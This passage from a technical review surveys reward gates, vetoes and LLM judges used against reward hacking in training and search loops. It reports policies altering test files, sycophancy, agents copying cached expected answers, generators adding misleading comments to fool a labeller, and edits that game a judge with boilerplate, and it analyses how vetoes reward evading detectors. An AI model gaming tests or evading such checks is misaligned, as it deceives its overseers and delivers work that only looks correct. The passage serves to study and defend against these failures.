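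The other task was a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the policy returns both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by altering the test file. When the reward depended only on the test, the policy cheated in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. With the product, it cheated in about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The sum did much worse than the product on this task.

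An example with invented numbers shows why the tasks differ. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.5 to an honest attempt and 0 to an obvious cheat, and the policy solves one puzzle in five. Under the sum, cheating earns 1 and an honest attempt averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Under the product, cheating earns 0 and an honest attempt averages 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In program repair, a correct small edit might earn 1.5 under the sum and 0.5 under the product, compared with 1 and 0 for a correct rewrite, so both rules favour the small edit. The choice between sum and product matters most when a policy can easily earn one signal by giving up the other.

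When the reward is a product, either factor can act as the gate. The unit tests in program repair are reliable, so the discriminator only ranks correct repairs. In the puzzle, the policy can fake the test, so the discriminator has to block the cheating. Unlike a frozen judge, the discriminator can adapt because it keeps learning. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to detect a pattern that had become common.

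In a third task, the policy wrote short stories and an LLM judge served as the gate, with $C$ set to 1 if Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite preferred the policy's story to a human one. More than half of the stories from a policy rewarded only for this verdict had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, while overwriting was nearly absent under the other methods. When the verdict instead gated the discriminator's score, the stories stayed closer to human ones. Another judge, GPT-5.5, preferred these stories to human ones 22% of the time, slightly less often than it preferred the first policy's.

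This comes close to testing one judge in two roles, since the judge's verdict was the whole reward in one run and a gate in the other. But the gated run also had human stories to imitate, so the improvement in style could come entirely from the discriminator. Neither run used a graded score from the judge. When the discriminator read full stories instead of summaries, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training.

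### A learned gate with adjustable severity

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a classifier specifically to hold a gate. First, a "hacker" policy learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught, while an "auditor" learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train a new policy on

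$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no gate. At very high severity, only answers that the auditor is almost certain about earn much.

The experiments covered sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and programs that cheat on their tests. As severity rose from zero, exploitation fell and task performance improved. The best severity was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for cheating. Above those values, exploitation kept falling, but the gate withheld too much reward from good answers.

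The auditor's average estimates suggest why. Among answers that the reward model scored highly, the auditor gave 0.89 to genuine ones and 0.21 to exploits. An answer with each of these estimates would keep the following share of its reward:

| Severity $\gamma$ | Genuine answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% |
| 10 | 31% | almost 0% |

The first increases in severity mostly hit exploits. After that, exploits have almost nothing left to lose, so further increases mainly penalise genuine answers.

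The gate also did better than another use of the same adversarial examples. In a separate run, the researchers used the hacker's outputs to retrain the reward model and then trained a policy on its score. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Cheating on tests | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
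| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Gate on original reward model | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

This is evidence that a separate gate works better than a repaired score, but the auditor was also a different classifier trained by a different method, so its use as a gate may not explain the whole difference. An LLM judge that sees only text might do less well. When GPT-4 classified the same highly scored answers from their text, it separated genuine answers from exploits less clearly than the auditor did.

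In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues changed how they rewarded the hacker. Its yield of verified exploits was 0.44 with the gated product as the reward, 0.63 when they instead subtracted a penalty of $\lambda(1-A)$ from the score, and 0.71 with a logarithmic penalty. Ordinary good answers also earn a high reward under the product, which weakens the pressure toward exploits. The comparison is confounded because the auditor kept learning from whichever hacker it faced. Still, a policy trained on the gated reward found many exploits.

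The auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers in each class at the chosen severities. Each rate is a single figure, so it doesn't show whether the auditor's errors grew as a policy trained against it. After gated training, 18.4% of programs still cheated on their tests, compared with 3.8% before reinforcement learning, which suggests that some exploits continued to earn reward.

A smooth gate of this kind also rewards any increase in the auditor's confidence, however high it already is. Raising the auditor's estimate from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of its reward an answer keeps from 81% to 98% at a severity of 2, and from 73% to 97% at a severity of 3. With a threshold at 0.8, the same change would not affect the reward. Making a smooth gate more severe therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to raise the auditor's estimate, even on answers the auditor already considers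 genuine.

### Vetoes against known exploits

A developer who has found a particular exploit can add a veto against it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, automate this during rubric training. For each prompt, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the policy's answer meets a criterion only on paper, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the rubric asked whether the output was a script, and the policy returned Python code. The new criterion required a broadcast script and not a program. An answer that fails any such criterion earns nothing:

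$$R = \bar q \prod_{i \in F} q_i$$

where $\bar q$ is the share of all criteria that the answer meets and $F$ is the set of criteria that forbid exploits. According to CARE, earlier rubric-based methods, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), had already used similar vetoes successfully.

The researchers compared the veto with averaging the new criteria into the score, on Qwen2.5-7B and without CARE's other component. The veto scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard and 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, while averaging scored 3.4 and 80.8. Training on the original, fixed rubrics gave 2.0 and 81.2. The advantage is modest, and the veto and averaging runs probably ended with different criteria, because the judge wrote them in response to different policies.

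A mistaken criterion also does more harm when it acts as a veto. When the judge looked for exploits without a reference answer, two stronger models both agreed with only 65% of its decisions, compared with 95% when it had one. A model trained with vetoes based on the decisions made without a reference scored 77.4 on InfoBench, lower than with the fixed rubrics. These audits checked whether the judge was right to add a criterion, but not how often it later passed answers that broke one.

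Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a narrower veto. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with a reward model for human preferences and a judge that checked whether each image matched its prompt. An audit of 205 failures found two recurring exploits, which were garbled text that nobody had asked for and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style. They had the judge detect both. If it finds either, the veto removes the positive part of the preference reward $z$:

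$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the judge detects an exploit and 0 otherwise. The image keeps its other rewards, and a negative $z$ does not change. The table shows how often Gemini-3.5-Flash preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, for two preference rewards.

| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Added to the reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
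| Veto where relevant to the prompt | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |

A second judge, GPT-5.4, also preferred the veto to the sum. But the veto did not raise the win rate above that of training without detectors. It mainly avoided the damage caused by adding the same signal to the reward. All these results come from one training seed per setting.

### Does a veto create a new target?

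A veto can still give the policy a reason to hide exploits from the detector. Ban and colleagues argue that a veto gives the policy no new target to exploit, because avoiding a detected exploit earns no extra reward, but this is true of the formula only in a limited sense. If the detector flags an image with a preference reward of 1.5, the reward drops to zero. Hiding the exploit from the detector restores the full 1.5. The better an exploit works on the preference model, the more the policy gains by evading the veto.

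Because the method compares outputs within a group, an image can also get a positive training signal merely by escaping detection. Suppose that four images have the same preference reward of 1 and equal other rewards, and that the detector flags two of them. The veto cuts the flagged images' preference rewards to 0. After the method subtracts the group's average, the two unflagged images are half a point above it and become more likely. Without the veto, all four would have been at the average, and training would have favoured none of them.

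CARE's formula rewards passing the forbidding criteria even before this comparison, because they also count in the average. The veto also increases the gain from fooling the judge, as a gate does compared with a penalty. If an answer meets four ordinary criteria and breaks a fifth that forbids an exploit, fooling the judge on the fifth adds 0.2 to the reward under plain averaging and 1 under the veto.

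The narrower claim still has some support. The type of veto that Ban and colleagues use never raises an output's raw reward. A policy that completely evaded the detectors would be back to optimizing the original preference reward. An added detector score, by contrast, can make up for a poor preference reward, so the policy can raise its total reward by producing dull images that the detectors score highly. The low win rates for the summed reward fit this explanation, although adding another equally weighted term also reduces the relative weight of the other rewards.

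### What gating costs

A gate provides no learning signal until an attempt passes it, and even then learning can be very slow. In the two-action model, with $\rho = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.95$ and a policy that initially favoured the shortcut, the policy took 1.2 million iterations to switch to the honest attempt. Li and colleagues' actual training runs lasted 500 steps.

Hard thresholds also amplify noise in the judge. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.8 and passes the gate in six out of ten runs. Two identical copies in one group could receive rewards of 0.8 and zero, and training would push the probability of the same text both up and down. A smooth gate reduces this problem but rewards the policy for continuing to raise the gate's score.

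Multiplication works as a gate only if the reward being multiplied can't be negative, and many reward models give negative scores. If a bad answer scores −2 and the gate multiplies that by 0.04, failing the check raises the reward to −0.08. Ban and colleagues avoid this by removing only positive rewards. Damani and colleagues require the second factor to stay positive, because otherwise passing the check could lower the reward.

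False alarms can also lower quality. Ban and colleagues' photorealism detector makes sense when a prompt asks for a cartoon, but not when it asks for a photograph. With the Arena reward model, applying the vetoes to every prompt lowered the win rate from 0.635 to 0.559. They avoided this by having a language model decide beforehand which vetoes applied to each prompt. That decision depends only on the prompt, so the policy cannot influence it.

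An output can also meet the requirements without being good. When Ban and colleagues rewarded an image model only for the share of the prompt's requirements that the judge found in the image, the trained model won 37% of comparisons with the original. Its images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Training on the preference reward alone gave a win rate of 51%, and training on both rewards gave 59%. The requirement score was graded, so the experiment didn't test a gate, but a pass/fail score would distinguish even less between acceptable images.

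CARE found a related limit when it used vetoes alone. The policy's win rate against the reference answers stayed fairly stable but levelled off early, because blocking exploits does not help a judge tell a good answer from a better one. CARE's other component turns differences in quality between the policy's best answer and the reference into stricter ordinary criteria. Used alone, it raised the win rate faster, but the rate fell after about 200 steps. With both components, the win rate reached 47% at step 300 and was still rising.

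## Judges inside selection and search loops

A judge can also steer a system whose weights never change, by choosing which answers, prompts or programs to keep. If those shape the next batch of candidates, the judge's errors can build up from round to round, much as they do in training.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, a coded evaluator scores the results, and promising programs go into the prompts for later rewrites. Some desirable properties, such as simplicity, are hard to express in code, so users can have a language model grade them. The grade can serve as a reward, alongside the other scores that steer the search, or as a hard constraint, with programs that fail the criterion discarded. The white paper does not compare the two uses.

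### Overruling the majority only with evidence

The harm from a judge's errors depends partly on what the judge may overrule. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to judge fixed sets of answers from small trained policies. They compared always returning the judge's preferred answer with returning the most common answer unless the evidence supported a replacement.

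For questions that come with documents, let $m$ be the majority answer, $s$ the judge's choice and $r$ a new answer that a model derives and checks separately. The certificate $c(a)$ is 1 if the answer $a$ appears word for word in the documents and 0 otherwise. The system returns

$$a = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c(r) = 1 \text{ and } c(m) = c(s) = 0 \\ s & \text{if } c(s) = 1 \text{ and } c(m) = 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

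If both the majority answer and the judge's choice appear in the documents, the majority answer stands, however strongly the judge prefers the other. The judge's choice can replace the majority answer only when a text search allows it. The search is crude, since it passes a wrong answer that appears anywhere in the documents and rejects a correct paraphrase.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents:

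| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge chooses freely | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Evidence required | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

The researchers ran the 30-question final test once, after finalizing the rule. The judge alone got 3 questions right, the majority 6 and the evidence rule 8. The evidence rule beat the judge on five questions and lost on none, but the p-value was still 0.06. On GSM8K, the 1.4-point difference between the judge and the evidence rule could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

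The new rule also changes more than the judge's authority. For arithmetic, it returns the separately derived answer if it can read one and the majority answer otherwise, so it never uses the judge's preference. The GSM8K results therefore don't show what happens when a judge needs evidence. On HotpotQA, the rule can return a new answer that the free judge could not have chosen. In the 30-question test, it kept the majority answer 22 times, took the judge's choice 4 times and used a new answer 4 times. It got two more questions right than the majority did, and the new answers could account for both. None of its eight changes replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, which is its clearest benefit.

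Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate as a training reward. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities and used the weighted sum as the reward only if the scores for logic and factual support both reached 0.5. Otherwise, the reward was the lower of those two scores. Policies trained on this reward did no better than those trained with plain GRPO. In a later pilot on 100 questions, the two scored 19% and 18%.

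They conclude that combining the seven scores into one number loses the distinctions between them. But the experiment was a weak test of gating, because the step scores had a third of the weight of the final outcome and the main runs sampled only two answers per prompt. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a gate has little effect on a pair of answers unless it changes which one scores higher.

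### Exploitation without training

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) measured judge exploitation in a loop that never updates a model. In each of twelve rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs for a task, and the two highest-scoring programs seeded the next round. Half of the score was the share of visible tests the program passed. The other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, set up as a judge according to the documentation of DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. Hidden tests, which had no influence on the search, measured whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as fooling the evaluator if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

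One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs fooled the evaluator. The winning program also merged intervals that do not touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. None of the visible tests would have exposed the error.

The bug could hardly have reached 90 of 96 programs unless it was common from the first round, so the search did not have to discover it. But the choice of judge affected whether the bug survived. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, only 4 programs fooled the evaluator and the search ended with correct code. In a separate test, the small judge solved the task itself in all three attempts, and the large one in only one of three. This fits Wang's finding that a judge's size is a poor guide to how well it resists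 exploitation, although the search was run only once with the small judge.

Gozel also ran the search once with the judge's score reduced to 0 or 1. Programs fooled the evaluator from the first round, and the run ended with an evaluator score of 1.0 and a true correctness of 0.83. The verdict was still one term in a sum, so it was not formally a gate. But it ranked programs that passed every visible test as a gate would, because their sum was 1.0 if the judge approved and 0.5 if it did not. One run is too few to tell whether binary verdicts reduce exploitation, but they did not prevent it here.

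In commit-first judging, a different defence, the judge writes its own solution before comparing the candidates with it. On the interval task, this cut the number of programs that fooled the evaluator to zero in both runs. On a second task, parsing durations written as text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own parser accepted malformed input, and in one run the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's solution (0.667), while the evaluator's score was 0.99. In the other run, the hidden-test score largely recovered, to 0.958.

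Even the success on intervals may have involved some luck, because the large judge rarely solved that task. Gozel recommends first asking a judge to solve the tasks and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This check cost about 15 pence for the large judge, but it requires trusted tests, which many tasks that need a judge do not have. Gozel's other two tasks showed no exploitation because the generator solved them correctly from the start.

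Reports of similar failures in evolutionary searches are mostly anecdotes without figures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, a system that collects programming puzzles requiring different combinations of skills. A language model labels the skills each puzzle needs, and the label determines the puzzle's place in the collection. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the labeller included those skills in its labels. The collection looked varied but consisted largely of simple, unrelated scripts. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

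A second system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that make a model respond unsafely, using a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as the score. The search found prompts that made the classifier flag safe responses. According to a developer quoted by Dharna and colleagues, a judge that compares responses was more resistant to this problem. That judge has no pass mark, so the change replaced one kind of ranking with another.

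Evaluators written as code can also be exploited. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that programs sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function mishandled.

### Prompt optimization in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In each loop, a language model proposes an edit to the prompt, and the system runs the edited prompt on a set of cases and keeps the edit if the score improves.

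One loop edited a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the expected format, and the software that read its output silently filled in 3 out of 5 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

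In another case, agents with access to files found cached results that contained the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, while the same system passed 68.1% without file access. One case had an absurd reference answer that treated a full stop as a serious violation, and passing it revealed the copying. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

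The parser caused the first failure and the test environment the second, so neither is a case of judge exploitation. A third incident did involve judge exploitation. A judge passed or failed each of the system's explanations by comparing it with a reference explanation. Although each verdict was binary, the loop maximised the pass rate. The optimizer found that certain terms helped explanations pass and wrapped every explanation in boilerplate that contained them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

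Wahi's current system gives a judge less authority. Let $S$ be the current prompt and $p$ a proposed edit. The system applies the edit only if

$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the edited prompt. $M$ is a set of fixed checks. They limit the number of edits and examples, forbid instructions to read files or run commands, and require that the prompt can still be parsed and that its output format has not changed. $T$ is the verdict of an LLM judge called the Teacher, which reads the edit and assesses, for example, whether it would generalise to new cases. $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher therefore holds a veto. It can't approve an edit that fails the fixed checks, and its approval adds nothing to the pass rate.

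Over roughly fifty iterations, the fixed checks and the repeat evaluation blocked or reversed 13 changes:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| System passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The table omits the Teacher's rejections and its successful approvals, so it does not give the Teacher's error rate. But six such failures in about fifty iterations show that approval based on reading an edit does not reliably predict how the edited prompt will perform. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three and the check allowed one.

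The repeat evaluation is also weak for written explanations and free-form answers, where $R$ depends on an LLM judge's verdicts. The boilerplate edit raised the judged pass rate by 57 points, so it would easily meet the condition on $R$, and the system would probably keep it unless the Teacher objected. The final decision in these cases still depends on a judge's score, although Wahi's stated aim is to base it on checks that persuasive wording cannot affect.

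Held-out cases only partly solve this. In the largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and by 10.5 points, or two more passes, on 19 held-out cases. This is some evidence that the prompt was not overfitted to the training cases. But the same kind of judge marked both sets, so a phrase the judge favours could raise both pass rates.

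### What a rejection gives away

When the Teacher rejects an edit, the optimizer receives the reasons and can try again, up to three attempts in total. The conversation carries over between attempts, so the optimizer can use every earlier objection. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to the Teacher.

A bare rejection shows that an edit failed but not how to change it, and it doesn't distinguish an edit that nearly passed from one that was far off. A graded score would make that distinction and show which direction is an improvement. Written reasons provide some of the same information. If the Teacher raises three objections to the first draft and one to the second, the optimizer has evidence that it is getting closer, even though both drafts failed. This guidance stops once a draft is accepted.

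This helps the task only to the extent that the Teacher objects to real faults. In the earlier sampling example, 30% of first drafts are good, and the Teacher accepts 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If feedback changes nothing, the precision of acceptance stays at 79%. In a second hypothetical case, feedback improves the edits, so that 50% of second drafts and 70% of third drafts are good. In a third, feedback only teaches the optimizer to please the Teacher, which then accepts 30% of bad second drafts and 50% of bad third drafts.

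| Effect of feedback | Edit accepted within three attempts | Accepted edits that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 79% |
| Drafts improve | 89% | 87% |
| Bad drafts become more persuasive | 87% | 62% |

A developer who looked only at acceptance rates could hardly tell the second case from the third. Comparing the true quality of edits accepted on the first and third attempts would help, but the developer would need a way to measure quality other than the Teacher. The cap of three attempts limits how much the optimizer can learn about the Teacher within one iteration, and each iteration starts with a fresh optimizer.

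Other systems deliberately use a judge's feedback to guide the search. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) present MADE, a system in which an LLM judge is the only measure of fitness. One model breaks a request into requirements, and the judge passes or fails each of them. The average result determines which half of the candidates become parents, so a candidate can make up for failing one requirement by passing others. The judge's comments, which the paper calls "the gradient of evolution", then guide the rewriting. On a software benchmark, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. However, the search applied only mild optimization pressure, with four candidates and three rounds, and a judge also supplied the final scores on two of the four benchmarks.

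*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) provides better evidence that a judge can guide a search towards real improvement. The system rewrites the program that controls a shopping agent over 40 rounds. A new program replaces the current one only if the judge gives it a higher average score, but comments on rejected programs also inform later rewrites. The researchers compared an LLM judge that used a fixed rubric with a judge whose code and prompts they had optimized against true rewards on clothing purchases. Both judges then stayed fixed during the search, which used other kinds of products.

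Starting from a basic program, the search with the optimized judge reached an average true reward of 0.79 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.70 for the fixed rubric. Most of the difference came from the programs the search wrote rather than from the final choice among them. On the tasks used during the search, the optimized judge's advantage was 0.083, and it would still have been 0.075 if the fixed-rubric searches had always chosen their best program. In a separate experiment, giving the search written comments as well as scores raised the reward from 0.658 to 0.698, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few runs.

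These results do not show that an ordinary LLM judge is safe to optimize against. The researchers had tuned the judge on true rewards, and the new tasks used the same reward rule. A version of the judge that made no language-model calls predicted rewards just as accurately, so ordinary code accounted for much of the judge's accuracy. The judge was also slightly less accurate on programs from searches it had guided, with an average error of 0.184, compared with 0.168 on programs from the fixed-rubric searches. It chose the wrong program as the best so far in an average of 8 of 40 rounds in the searches it had guided and in none in the fixed-rubric searches.

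The judge also returned a pass/fail verdict, but the search used only the graded score to decide which programs to keep. Teng and colleagues therefore did not test whether a gate would have done better or worse.

### Limits that carry over, and limits that do not

A limit on optimization pressure that works in training may not work for selection or prompt editing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the three using mathematics and published results, without new experiments on language models. One limit that carries over is a bound on the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$. Let $g$ be the average judge score minus the average true quality, and let the judge's error on any output lie within a range of width $M$. Then

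$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

This holds whether the policy $\pi$ comes from training, selection or a new prompt. When a system submits the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so capping $n$ also limits how much the judge's overestimate can grow.

The limit is loose. If the judge only overrates answers, by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then $M = 1$ and the average overestimate can grow by up to 0.56 with 4 samples and 0.96 with 16. In a loop, the bound also covers only one round at a time, because survivors from one round change the prompt for the next, and the next bound is relative to that new prompt. The separate bounds can't simply be added up to limit the distance from the starting point.

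A limit on prompt edits does not provide this guarantee, although it resembles a KL penalty. One new line can change a model's behaviour on every input, while a page of additions may change almost nothing. If the limit applies per round, small edits can also accumulate. The limit still makes edits easier to review, and a developer can measure the change in behaviour separately.

Other protections carry over more easily, because they apply to the outputs or the evidence rather than to the method of optimization. Developers can filter outputs, withhold test cases and plant impossible cases whether they are training a model, choosing among samples or editing a prompt. They can also use a panel of judges, but as with a majority vote, its members may share their errors.

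Whether a limit helps also depends on which outputs the judge misscores. Wahi shows this with five possible outputs. The original policy produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. One scorer gives its highest marks to the two rarest outputs, and the other gives its highest mark to the most common output, which has a true value of 0. The table shows the average true value of the output that each method returns. Wahi's example has no gate, so the last row is an addition that applies a pass mark of 0.8 to the same numbers and picks at random among the outputs that pass.

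| Method | Scorer overrates rare outputs | Scorer overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Highest score of 8 samples | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Highest score, unlimited samples | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt change of limited strength | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Gate at 0.8, unlimited samples | 0.79 | 0.22 |

When the errors are rare, limiting the number of samples or the strength of the prompt change avoids most of the damage. The gate does best, for the same reason as in the earlier example with misleading top marks. When the errors are common, even a little optimization is enough to exploit them, and the gate does better than choosing the highest score but worse than not using the judge at all.
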